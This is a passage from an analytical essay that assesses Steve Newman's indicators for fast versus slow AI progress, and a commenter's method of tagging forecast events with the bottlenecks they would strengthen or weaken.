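The indicator about larger models is the clearest miss, since Greenblatt saw no very large jump from the bigger training runs of 2025. Yet Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, lists the initial training of larger models as one of four drivers of progress that have all kept working. Both can be right, because larger models can contribute to progress without producing a very large jump. Newman had asked for an advance at least as large as the one from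 GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so an analyst who now counts smaller gains as success has changed the test.

The breakthrough indicator was too vague to grade. Newman asked for a fundamentally new technique each year, but a footnote allowed for "breakthroughs" that come from gradual progress crossing a threshold, which could describe almost any strong model. In a later Second Thoughts post, *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, he asked whether the path to AGI would include "aha" moments or be a long slow grind.

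Newman thought the most important question was how much AI was speeding up AI research, but left it off the public list because outsiders might not be able to see the answer. METR's assessment later found that the overall pace of progress had doubled. This is a much larger effect than the slow scenario had allowed for, which was AI making researchers about twice as fast. METR's finding is therefore stronger evidence against the slow scenario than most of the nine public indicators.

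Taken literally, Newman's rule for the fast path has not been met, since several indicators have no clear reading and one failed. Newman also wrote that slow, unreliable progress on multiple indicators would be strong evidence that AGI was not around the corner. Strong progress on many indicators and weak progress on several others could satisfy parts of both rules. Probabilities for each indicator would have avoided this by showing how much one failure should count against several successes.

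The set also does little to separate a takeoff from compute-bound progress. In Newman's fast scenario, AI improves its own algorithms, but computing capacity is the only input that progress still needs. A reader asked whether Newman would change his mind if AI made a company's researchers effectively ten times faster, a speed-up the reader thought about 20 per cent likely by January 2027. Another reader replied that compute and research judgment would limit the speed-up to twofold at most. None of the nine indicators would have shown which reader was right.

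### Tagging events with bottlenecks

Another commenter suggested linking each event to the bottleneck it would strengthen or remove. In 2023, the commenter had used lessons from the chip industry to work out two slow scenarios and had identified four bottlenecks in each. The bottlenecks included the need for large, infrequent capital projects, the difficulty of earning profits from large models, and the difficulty of replacing experiments with theory. About 30 possible events each had one or more bottleneck tags, with a plus if the event would suggest a stronger bottleneck and a minus if a weaker one.

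If research advances mainly through the largest and most expensive projects, that would suggest that theory cannot replace experiments. If AI designs markedly better experiments than existing methods do, that would suggest that theory can replace them. Claude has used experimental compute more efficiently than human experts, which is arguably an early sign of such an improvement in design. If training became continuous instead of happening in separate large runs, capital projects would be less of a bottleneck.

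Tags help an analyst find gaps and overlaps. Seven of the events bear on whether theory can replace experiments, which is close to the question that separates a takeoff from compute-bound progress. Events with the same tag may have a common cause, so she should check whether they are independent before adding their weights.

But like the marks in analysis of competing hypotheses, a plus or minus doesn't show how strong the evidence is. Practical fusion power and theory-driven AI research both get minuses, although the latter would be much more informative about a software-driven takeoff. The commenter also gave no dates or probabilities. Tags therefore work best as an extra column in the table of probabilities. In the worked example, such a column would have shown before any calculation that candidates 2 to 7 provide little evidence on whether more thinking can replace experiments.
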